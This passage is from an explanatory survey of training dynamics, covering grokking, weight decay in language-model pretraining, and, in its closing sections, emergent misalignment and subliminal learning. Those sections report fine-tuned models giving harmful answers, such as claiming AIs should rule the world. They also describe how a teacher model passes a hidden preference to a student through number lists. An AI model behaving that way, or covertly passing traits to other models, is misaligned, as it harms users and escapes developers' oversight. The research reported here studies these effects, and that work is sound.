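| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | – | 0 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

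The fourth column is calculated from their reported averages. The last column is the time that weight decay alone would take to shrink the weights from their size at memorisation to their size at the end of the run. If V is the sum of squared weights, this time is log(V at memorisation / V at the end) / (2ηλ). The 2 is there because squared weights decay at twice the rate of the weights.

The law works well for λ between 0.1 and 1, where reducing λ tenfold makes the delay about 12 times as long. Truong and colleagues compared the total number of steps, which rose only sixfold, and attributed the shortfall to differences in the size of the weights. Most of the shortfall disappears if the count starts at memorisation. Correcting for the size of the weights makes the prediction slightly worse, since it lowers the expected ratio from 10 to about 8.5.

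The failures at λ = 0.01 provide little evidence about the law, because those runs stopped after 15,000 steps and the law implies a delay of more than 100,000. At λ = 2, however, the formula fails. It predicts no delay, because the weights were already as small at memorisation as at the end, yet the three networks that generalised took longer to do so than any others in the table.

The upper limit on weight decay also varies between networks. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, transformers four times as wide did best at λ = 5, a value at which none of the networks in the table generalised.

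The law is less accurate when the learning rate changes. Truong and colleagues reduced it from 0.002 to 0.0001, which should have made grokking take 20 times as long. The average instead rose about 120-fold, from 840 steps to 100,350. They report that a straight line accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in the number of steps, but that line gives a negative number at the highest learning rate. They suggest that the size of the weights at memorisation may also depend on the learning rate.

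Pracher and colleagues covered far more settings, training small networks on addition modulo 23 with every combination of 84 learning rates (η) and 90 weight decays (λ), 7,560 runs in all. Among the networks that grokked, the step at which test accuracy first reached 10 per cent was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). In a smaller grid of transformers, the step at which accuracy reached 80 per cent followed the same relationship.

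The grid also contained the regions that their theory predicts. Networks memorised without generalising when ηλ was small, and failed to fit the training data when weight decay was too strong. But Pracher and colleagues fitted the boundaries between the regions to the observed outcomes, so the agreement confirms the shape of the boundaries but does not show that the theory could have predicted their location.

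### What the law leaves out

The law describes how the delay changes with ηλ. Predicting the length of the delay also requires the constant of proportionality, which is the number of steps times ηλ and varies widely between studies. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), listed in the table below, trained networks on modular addition and multiplication together.

| Study | Weight decay λ | Steps | Steps × ηλ |
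|---|---|---|---|
| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (feed-forward networks) | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 220,000 to 25,333 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Truong and colleagues (transformers) | 0.1 to 1 | 12,100 to 1,000 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* | 0.1 to 1 | 97,967 to 13,333 | 8 to 13 |
| Mehendale and Chopra (transformers) | 1 | 6,500 to 21,000 | 6.5 to 21 |

The delay is measured from the start of training in the last two rows and from memorisation in the others, but this makes little difference because memorisation was comparatively quick. The constant changes much less than the weight decay within each of the first three studies, but varies about thirtyfold across the table.

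Like Truong and colleagues, Mehendale and Chopra trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, with the same optimiser, learning rate and weight decay of 1. One difference is that Mehendale and Chopra used 30 per cent of the table for training instead of half. Power and colleagues had found that less data makes grokking slower, but ηλ does not account for this effect or for the threefold variation between Mehendale and Chopra's own runs, which differed only in their random starting points.

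Their slow runs also rule out the simplest version of the weight-size theory, in which excess weight merely fades away. At these settings, weight decay alone shrinks a weight to 2 per cent of its initial value within 4,000 steps, so the excess would have been gone long before step 21,000. Either the gradient kept rebuilding the memorised answers or the general circuit was still forming. Theories based on circuits or features are compatible with either explanation.

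### Predicting and preventing grokking

The best evidence that someone can predict the delay comes from a follow-up, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), by the same group as the sweep above. Truong and colleagues assumed that grokking happens when V, the sum of squared weights, falls to a critical value V*, so that

delay = log(V at memorisation / V*) / (2κηλ)

κ corrects for AdamW shrinking the weights about four times more slowly than weight decay alone would. They measured κ and V* at a single setting, where κ was 0.252 and V* was about 2,500. V was about 11,900 at memorisation, so with ηλ = 0.001 the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

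They then used these two numbers to predict the delay in 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The delays covered a 41-fold range. The average error was 17.7 per cent, about as much as the delay varied between runs with identical settings. When they also included other moduli and another architecture, the average error rose to 23.3 per cent, and for modulus 53 it was 67 per cent.

These are predictions made from the state of the network at memorisation, but nobody has derived κ or V* from the network and its data. The group's two papers also give different values for κ. The weights seemed to shrink about three times as fast in the first paper as in the second, partly because the first allowed the curve it fitted to V to level off above zero.

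The follow-up also tested whether grokking depends on weight decay. After memorisation, three networks continued training normally, three continued without weight decay, and three continued with their overall weight size held constant. All three networks that trained normally grokked, and none of the other six did, so weight decay was necessary for grokking in these networks.

But shrinking the weights was not enough. Multiplying every weight by the same number mostly rescales the outputs and leaves the answers unchanged, so the weights must also change direction. By the time test accuracy rose in the networks that grokked, their weights had turned about 47 degrees from their direction at memorisation, while the weights of the networks that did not grok turned only about 12 degrees.

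Another intervention supports the same conclusion. Truong and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 0.9 once the network had memorised the training data, which by their formula should have shortened the delay by about 400 steps. Instead, the median delay increased by 80 steps. With only three runs, the uncertainty was nearly as large as the expected reduction, but there is no sign that shrinking the weights by hand has the same effect as weight decay.

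### Grokking without weight decay

Many arithmetic networks never generalise without weight decay. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, every network with weight decay grokked and none did without it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same for networks trained with Adam to add modulo 31. That study also measured the size of the part of the weights that does not affect the training outputs. Early in training, it was smaller in runs with weight decay, as the theory predicts. But it was larger in some runs that grokked than in others that only memorised, so no single threshold separated the two outcomes.

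Some networks grok without weight decay, including the one in Power and colleagues' million-step run and Liu and colleagues' molecule network. Liu and colleagues attributed their network's late improvement to some implicit regularisation. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), networks with only about 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10. They grokked in 20 per cent of runs without weight decay, 90 per cent with a weight decay strength of λ = 0.1, and none at λ = 1.

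Mehendale and Chopra provide the clearest evidence against the theory that weight decay determines how long the delay lasts. Besides transformers, they trained a network with one hidden layer of units that square their inputs, using squared loss. It reached 97.8 per cent training accuracy by step 8,000, while its test accuracy was still below 5 per cent. Test accuracy passed 95 per cent at about step 12,700 without weight decay and about step 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. If weight decay determined the delay, test accuracy should have risen much sooner with it than without it.

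The choice of loss may explain this. Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so a network can classify nearly all its examples correctly while its outputs are still far from their targets. The remaining squared error could then keep changing the features even without weight decay. When Mehendale and Chopra trained the same kind of network with cross-entropy, which uses the softmax, stronger weight decay brought grokking forward from step 10,100 to step 2,300. This result fits the theory about rounding errors, but also any theory in which the network needs some remaining error to learn from.

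In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a feed-forward network grokked without weight decay while its weights grew throughout training. Liu and colleagues' theory rules this out unless some other regulariser was at work. With still more training, the network stopped generalising. A small amount of weight decay kept the weights from growing, and test accuracy stayed high. So weight decay may sometimes matter more for keeping a general solution than for finding it.

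*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), by contrast, concludes that weight decay drives the later compression of the network but not its generalisation. In a network trained on sequences of brackets, removing weight decay after grokking lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This conclusion is too strong, because an experiment that starts after grokking cannot show what grokking requires. In the experiments by Truong and colleagues, removing weight decay at memorisation prevented grokking.

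### Does falling rank cause grokking?

In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, effective rank fell fastest after test accuracy jumped, but the fall began about 1,900 steps before test accuracy reached 95 per cent. When the fall began, test accuracy had already started to rise in 28 of 29 runs. Networks that memorised without grokking also lost 15 to 23 per cent of their effective rank, compared with about 60 per cent in those that grokked.

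Timing alone cannot settle the matter, so they limited the rank of some matrices from the start of training by writing each as a product of two thinner ones. Writing a matrix as a product itself changes how gradient descent behaves, so they compared each limited network with one that used the same kind of product without a limit. In the network with one hidden layer, using a product without a limit made grokking seven to eight times faster. Without the comparison, that speedup would have seemed to come from low rank.

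In the transformer, the solution needs about 13 directions in the matrix that feeds the hidden units. Limiting that matrix to 32 directions hardly changed the average delay (14,350 steps, compared with 14,100 without the limit), and tighter limits made grokking less reliable. Limiting the matrix that encodes the numbers stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking. These results are evidence against low rank as the cause, because imposing it early should then have helped the networks grok.

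Other measurements confirm that a grokked network is still changing. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) found that the rank of the matrix that encodes the numbers reached its final level about 20,000 steps after grokking. It also cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of the periodic circuit reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking. In these experiments, the circuit forms first, then test accuracy rises, and then the rank settles at a low level. This order agrees with the phases that Nanda and colleagues described.

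### Which theories can be true together

The theories about weight size, circuits and lazy training are largely compatible, because they describe different aspects of the same process. Large weights make training lazy, and a lazy network tends to memorise. Weight decay then weakens the memorised solution while the features change and a circuit that generalises replaces it. Rounding errors can stop this process but do not explain why it is slow. Most of the evidence from transformers trained on modular arithmetic fits this combined account.

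The explanations conflict mainly over weight decay. In Kim's model the delay becomes infinite as weight decay approaches zero, whereas in Gning and Dohmatob's model it is shortest with no weight decay. Both results are correct for their own models. In Kim's model, the training examples contain no further information that could correct the weights, so only weight decay can move them. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the examples still provide a weak signal in favour of the useful input. Real networks seem to include both kinds, and Mehendale and Chopra's network with one hidden layer behaves more like Gning and Dohmatob's model. The learning curve called "grokking" may therefore have several causes.

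No theory can predict which kind a new network will be before it is trained. The theories also don't predict their key thresholds, such as the critical size of the weights or the feature strength at which test accuracy rises. Researchers have to measure these in similar networks as they grok.

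## What weight decay does in large language models (2023)

Weight decay helps many small networks to generalise when they train on the same few examples thousands of times. Developers also use it for large language models, which train on most of their text only once or a few times. Weight decay still improves these models, although the original reason for using it hardly applies to them.

*A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) worked out that reason for linear networks. As in the two-weight example, weight decay removes any part of the weights that the training examples do not determine. If the targets contain random errors, weight decay also stops the network from fitting some of those errors. The best strength is then the variance of the errors divided by the average squared size of the true weights, so noisier data need more decay. Weight decay also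 lowered the error on new words in a network with about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English.

A language model that makes only one pass through its training data has little chance to overfit. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found almost no gap between training loss and held-out loss, even without weight decay. GPT-3's developers wrote in 2020 that they included weight decay for "a small amount of regularization". But in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that weight decay lowered the training loss itself by about 0.02, and that the benefit appeared only after about 80 per cent of training. Regularization limits how closely a model fits its data, so it should, if anything, raise the training loss.

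### Normalisation and the effective learning rate

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network to a standard spread. Suppose a unit computes the sum w·x, and normalisation then subtracts the average of this sum over many inputs and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling w doubles the sum, the average and the standard deviation, so the result does not change.

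In such a layer, a penalty on squared weights (an L2 penalty) cannot make the network's function simpler, because shrinking the weights reduces the penalty without changing what the network computes (van Laarhoven, 2017, *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*).

The size of the weights does affect training, however. Let r be the length of w and u its direction, so that w = ru and the loss depends only on u. The longer w is, the less a given change in it alters its direction, so the gradient is smaller:

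gradient at w = (gradient at u) / r

A step of gradient descent moves w by η times this gradient. Dividing by r once more gives the change in direction:

change in u ≈ −(η/r²) × (gradient at u)

The effective learning rate for the direction is therefore η/r². For example, if η is 0.1 and the gradient at length 1 is 0.5, a weight vector of length 1 moves by 0.05 and turns by about 2.9 degrees. At length 2 the gradient is 0.25, so the vector moves by 0.025 and turns by about 0.7 degrees, a quarter as much. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so its steps have the same length in both cases and its effective learning rate is η/r.

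Without weight decay, the weights w in these layers keep growing. Changing the length of w doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to w, and by Pythagoras's theorem every step makes w a little longer. This lowers the effective learning rate. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that in the first layer of an image classifier, the rate fell tenfold within 50 passes through the data. With weight decay, it stayed roughly constant between scheduled cuts, and the larger steps this allowed explained nearly all the improvement in generalisation.

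### Where the weights settle

With weight decay, the growth eventually stops. Each step of plain gradient descent shrinks r² by about 2ηλr² and adds η²G²/r², where G is the typical length of the gradient at r = 1. The two effects cancel when

r⁴ = ηG²/(2λ)

At this length, w turns by ηG/r² = √(2ηλ) radians per step. (Van Laarhoven's paper prints the equilibrium rate as √(η/λ), but its equations give √(ηλ).) If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. The angle doesn't depend on G, so it is the same whether the gradients are large or small.

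Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, did a similar calculation for AdamW, the version of Adam that most language-model developers have used. A vector of C weights settles at a length of about √(ηC/(2λ)). With a learning rate η of 0.0006 and a weight decay λ of 0.1, a typical weight is about 0.055 in size, and the vector turns by about 0.14 degrees per step at the usual momentum setting.

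The calculation treats the updates as pure noise, which real updates are not. The predicted rotation still matched measurements in an image classifier and in a version of GPT-2 with extra normalisation. Kosson and colleagues found that the rotation was often close to the prediction in ordinary transformers too, although these are only approximately insensitive to the size of their weights.

The researchers then removed weight decay, held the length of each weight vector fixed and rotated it at the predicted rate. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.18 with ordinary weight decay and 3.21 without it. Controlled rotation also gave a loss of 3.18, so it provided the full benefit of weight decay in this model.

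### Why Adam needs a separate decay step

Weight decay and an L2 penalty are equivalent for plain gradient descent, but *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that they differ under Adam. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides each weight's gradient, including the part from the penalty, by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, but one usually has gradients of about 10 and the other of about 0.1. With λ = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.01 to each gradient. Adam then divides each gradient by its typical size, so the penalty shrinks the first weight by about 0.001η and the second by about 0.1η. Loshchilov and Hutter instead shrank the weights in a separate step, which Adam does not rescale, so both weights lose 0.01η. This is called decoupled weight decay, and Adam with this change is called AdamW. On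 image classification, AdamW's test error was about 15 per cent lower than that of Adam with the penalty.

Kosson and colleagues suggest that AdamW improves on Adam with an L2 penalty because it makes the weights in different layers change direction at similar rates. In an image classifier, the rates were similar under AdamW but differed about thirtyfold under Adam with an L2 penalty, and forcing them to be equal roughly closed the gap in accuracy. D'Angelo and colleagues also obtained the lower training loss in language models with an ordinary L2 penalty, so that effect does not depend on using AdamW's form of weight decay.

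### One pass over plentiful text

D'Angelo and colleagues reproduced the pattern Hoffmann and colleagues had seen. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on web text for 50,000 steps, with λ set to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The models with weight decay had a higher loss than the model without it for much of training, but a lower loss at the end.

They explain this with a result for linear regression. After t steps of stochastic gradient descent, the excess error is at most about

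(1 − ημ)^t D² + ησ²

where D is the initial distance from the best weights, μ is the smallest curvature of the loss and σ² measures the noise in the gradients. Suppose μ is 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the first term is 0.37D² with η = 0.1 and 0.14D² with η = 0.2. The higher rate makes more progress but doubles the noise term. The usual cut in the learning rate towards the end of training then removes most of the noise and leaves the progress. Weight decay has a similar effect to the higher rate in this example, because it keeps the weights small and so raises the effective learning rate.

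To test the explanation, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without weight decay but raised its learning rate during training so that η/r matched that of a run with weight decay. The loss curves coincided throughout. So an unusual learning-rate schedule could replace weight decay, at least in 32-bit arithmetic.

In bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that is standard for language models, the same substitution made training diverge. This format stores 7 binary digits of each number's fraction, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format, so it rounds much more coarsely. In another experiment with longer passages and a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without weight decay diverged late in training and did not recover. Training was stable with weight decay or with 32-bit arithmetic. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented divergence, but made training slower.

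Stability in this sense differs from staying below the edge of stability. Saether, Kolic and colleagues found in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) that weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness in small image networks, but that training still reached the edge. In one type of network, the sharpness then levelled off at about 80 instead of the expected 100. The loss still rose and fell from step to step, so training was not stable in the textbook sense even though the sharpness was below the textbook limit.

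### Many passes over scarce text

D'Angelo and colleagues concluded that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". But they trained their language models on almost no repeated text, and the case for regularisation is much stronger when developers run short of text and repeat it.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how best to train on 200 million tokens if computation were free. With the usual λ of 0.1, models overfitted when they trained for too many passes, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each size of model:

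| Weights | Passes over the text | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

The paper describes the best weight decay as 30 times the usual value, which is right for the two largest models, but the smallest needed eight times. With these settings, larger models were always better. The curve fitted to the results gives a loss of about 3.78 for the smallest model and 3.47 for the largest. Well-tuned ridge regression similarly removes the peak in test error.

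Two studies support the result. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, estimated how much extra loss comes from repeating text, and found that a λ of 1.0 reduced their measure of overfitting by about 70 per cent. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best weight decay rises with the number of repetitions, up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million weights.

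Strong weight decay also quickly erases a model's earlier updates. After k further steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)^k of an update remains, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001, half of an update is gone after about 6,900 steps if λ is 0.1 and after about 220 if λ is 3.2. With strong decay, the weights are therefore roughly an average of recent updates, which plausibly favours patterns that recur throughout the text over details of single passages.

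Weight decay clearly reduces overfitting here, but perhaps not in the way Krogh and Hertz described. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained image classifiers for many passes, and some runs ended with the same training loss and the same size of weights but different test errors. These runs had the same penalised loss, so it could not explain the difference, which depended on the learning rate earlier in training. They suggest that weight decay stops the training loss from reaching zero, so the noise from random batches persists and acts as the regulariser. The experiments on repeated text do not show whether this also happens in language models.

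### Fine-tuning after pretraining

Developers usually fine-tune a language model after pretraining, and the weight decay that gives the lowest pretraining loss may not be the best preparation. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different values of λ and then fine-tuned them on six sets of reasoning problems:

| Model design and size | Training tokens per weight | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ for results after fine-tuning |
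|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model that was best after fine-tuning was not the best before it. Han and colleagues tried only a few values of λ for each model, so the best values are approximate. They found that models pretrained with more weight decay overfitted less and had internal features that a linear classifier could separate more easily. Either could help with fine-tuning, but the experiments do not show which matters.

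Growing weights may also make a model harder to retrain. The developers of OLMo 2 exempted its token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) from weight decay. According to *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026), exempt weights drift and grow during pretraining, which lowers their effective learning rate.

### Muon and the timing of weight decay

Many developers have replaced AdamW with Muon since 2025. *MeqMuon* (2026) lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon. Developers who use Muon still need to control the size of the weights. *AdaMuon* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues added weight decay to Muon in 2025 because the weights otherwise grew too large for bfloat16 to store precisely.

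Muon's updates have a roughly fixed size, so the relative step (the size of an update divided by the size of the weights) depends mainly on the size of the weights. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) used this to study what happens after weight decay stops, in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights, using weight decay with λ = 0.15 for the first 44 per cent of training and none afterwards.

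When the weight decay stopped, the model's loss was 0.26 higher than that of a model trained without any, so a comparison at that point would have favoured training without weight decay. The model caught up only after 73 per cent of training, but its final loss was 0.0275 lower, which means it gave the correct next token about 3 per cent more probability on average. It also did better than a model trained with the best constant weight decay tested.

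Early decay helped because it left the weights smaller. At the end of training, they were still only 60 to 66 per cent as large as in the model without decay, so the training steps had remained larger relative to the weights. In smaller models with 162 million weights, Arefin and colleagues fixed the size of the weights and replayed the relative steps recorded in earlier runs. The steps from the run with early decay lowered the final loss by about 0.022, slightly more than the original difference of 0.017. Most of the gain came from steps taken after the decay had ended.

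But larger relative steps do not always help. A shorter period of decay improved the final loss if it came at the start of training but worsened it if it began 60 per cent of the way through, even though it shrank the weights by the same factor. Arefin and colleagues do not know why. They ran most settings only once. With AdamW, early decay helped a model with 162 million weights but not one with 405 million.

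### What developers still set by trial

If weight decay works by controlling the relative step, a developer should be able to control that step directly instead. Hyperball, from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), does so by fixing the sizes of the weights and the updates. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reproduces Hyperball's behaviour by changing only Muon's learning-rate schedule. *HyperTransfer* (2026) derives how runs with different weight decay could follow the same loss curve if their effective learning rates matched. These results agree with the experiments on GPT-2, and the effective learning rate is now the leading explanation of weight decay in pretraining on plentiful text.

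The explanation does not establish what the effective learning rate should be. *MuonGS* (2026) states that researchers do not fully understand why controlling the weights helps or how much control is needed. In its experiments with long training runs, letting the weights grow slowly worked better than fixing their size.

The usual λ of 0.1 is a convention dating from GPT-3. Han and colleagues found that the best value for AdamW was five to ten times higher when models were trained on 20 tokens per weight. For Muon, Arefin and colleagues found that constant weight decay helped models with 162 million and 405 million weights, made almost no difference at 1.4 billion and did not help at 3.4 billion, although temporary decay still did.

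Developers also have to choose how weight decay relates to the learning rate. In the usual version of AdamW, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a coefficient λ, so the decay weakens as the learning rate falls. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) varies λ with the learning-rate schedule, and its largest Muon model reached the same loss 30 per cent faster. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) studies a common method of tuning the learning rate on a small model and rescaling it for a large one. On long runs, the method worked well only when the rescaling left the amount of decay per step unchanged.

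## Fine-tuning that changes behaviour far from its examples (2025)

Developers usually fine-tune a language model to make a narrow change, such as better results on one kind of problem. In 2025 two groups found that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of one kind could change a model's answers to quite different questions. Betley and colleagues called their result emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model. Cloud and colleagues called theirs subliminal learning. In both cases gradient descent lowered the loss on the examples as expected, but the models also learned other behaviour, which was surprising.

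### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley's team at the nonprofit Truthful AI collected 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by an answer containing an unlabelled security flaw. They fine-tuned several models on them, including GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but when the researchers asked it for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs should rule the world.

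The fine-tuned models gave harmful answers 20 per cent of the time on a short list of eight questions and 5.9 per cent on a longer list. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting, so the lower figure is more representative. The original GPT-4o almost never gave harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker effect, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code.

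*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists two control datasets that did not produce the effect: secure code, and insecure code presented as educational. The second is more informative because the code was still insecure and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. Betley and colleagues also compared their models with ones fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. The models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to innocent questions, such as "What's your wish?", much more often, so the effect is not simply a loss of refusals.

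Fine-tuning on other data produced harmful answers more often than fine-tuning on code. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and the models gave harmful answers about 40 per cent of the time.

The effect of insecure code has proved less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They twice compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned both times, and three others were once. Size can't fully explain which models are affected, because Betley and colleagues had found a strong effect in a model with 32 billion weights, though the two studies measured misalignment differently.

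### The broad change as the cheaper one

Turner, Soligo and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2025 based on implicit bias. They argued that, for the same loss, making the model behave badly in general takes smaller weight changes than making only its medical answers bad. They also found the general solution more stable when they disturbed the weights. The proposed bias towards small changes from the pretrained weights resembles the preference for minimum-norm solutions in linear models.

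A two-weight example shows how this could work. Suppose that fitting some bad medical advice means raising the score of harmful answers by 10. Fine-tuning can change a weight g, which affects harmful answers on every subject with strength 3, or a weight n, which affects only medical answers with strength 1. The examples fit exactly when

3g + n = 10

Gradient descent starts from no change, moves along the direction (3, 1) and ends at g = 3 and n = 1. The squared changes add up to 10, and the score of harmful answers on unrelated subjects rises by 9. The narrow solution, g = 0 and n = 10, fits the examples equally well, but its squared changes add up to 100.

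The result depends on the two strengths. If g had strength 1 and n had strength 3, training would end at g = 1 and n = 3, and unrelated answers would hardly change. So the explanation requires pretraining to have given the model a strong, general way of representing bad behaviour.

Narrow solutions exist in real models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Soligo and colleagues obtained one by penalising changes from the original model's output probabilities. In the example, penalising changes to answers on other subjects would push g towards zero and leave n to fit the training examples.

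Training without such a penalty doesn't seem to find these solutions easily. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset. None produced a model that fitted the examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. This is consistent with the efficiency account, though changing the learning rate is only one way to look for such a model.

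### Personas, distance and overtraining

Researchers at OpenAI looked for the general representation directly, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal values into many separate features. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), identifies a "toxic persona" feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Artificially raising this feature pushed the original model towards misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Raising a single one caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. These features could be the g in the example, so the persona and efficiency accounts can both be true.

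Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that any single change accounts for the effect. Before fine-tuning, they ran 822 test questions through each model and measured how far its internal values were from their average on the training examples. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training examples got more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is for groups of up to 20 questions, using the layer that gave the best result, so predictions for single questions would be worse. Models merely told to play an evil character showed no such pattern.

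They also compared the directions in which different datasets had shifted a model's internal values. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Rewriting content in another format, such as by turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

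This is good evidence against a universal "bad character" direction. It is weaker evidence against the efficiency account, which requires only some shared feature that is easy to change. That feature could differ between advice and code.

The timing of misalignment is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning and found that, on average, models had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-code task before misalignment became statistically detectable. They conclude that misalignment comes from overtraining. In the two-weight example, however, g grows from the first step, in proportion to n. The two findings are compatible if harmful answers become common only once they score higher than ordinary ones, but nobody has shown that this causes the lag.

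In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still described the reason for such broad generalisation as "contested".

### A preference learned from numbers

Cloud and colleagues used two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They train the student on about 10,000 of these continuations, which contain only numbers, without giving it the instruction. They then ask the student to name its favourite animal.

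Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) later repeated this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The student named cats in 91.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 3.1 per cent for the model before fine-tuning and 2.9 per cent for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. Cloud and colleagues had also reported the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. It appeared only when the teacher and student had the same or closely matched base models.

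### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that accounts for part of this. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ. For any set of inputs, let J be the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs have then changed by about JΔ. If the student trains to match them using half the squared error, its first step is

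student's step = η Jᵀ(JΔ)

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this step by Δ, weight by weight, and adding up the products gives

Δ · (student's step) = η × (squared length of JΔ)

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student cannot, to first order, move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. Δ was a gradient descent step on the teacher's own loss, so to the same order the student's step cannot raise that loss, even though the student is never trained on the examples used to compute it.

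For instance, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its score for favouring cats is 2a + b. A training step adds 0.2 to the teacher's a and 0.1 to its b, which raises its score by 0.5. If the output on some number prompt is a + 2b, the teacher's output rises by 0.4. A student that starts with the same weights and learns to match this output adds 0.08 to its a and 0.16 to its b, so its score rises by 0.32. If the output were a − 3b, the student's score would rise by only 0.01. If it were a − 2b, the student's score would not change, because the teacher's training step would leave that output the same.

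If the student and teacher start from different weights, training the student to match the teacher's outputs mostly corrects for that difference, which is unrelated to cats. In a deep network, the derivatives also differ.

Li, Ying and colleagues tested this with small networks on MNIST. Besides the ten outputs for the digits, the networks had extra outputs that played no part in the teacher's training. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it then classified 75 per cent of real digits correctly. A student with a different starting point from the teacher's scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as guessing.

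### From one step to a language model

The theorem guarantees only that the first step does not point the wrong way. Training takes thousands of steps, and the derivatives change as it proceeds. Li, Ying and colleagues argue that a helpful component remains at every step while the rest averages out like noise, but they assume this averaging. Zhang and Chen found that in small networks the student's accuracy first rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from the starting point.

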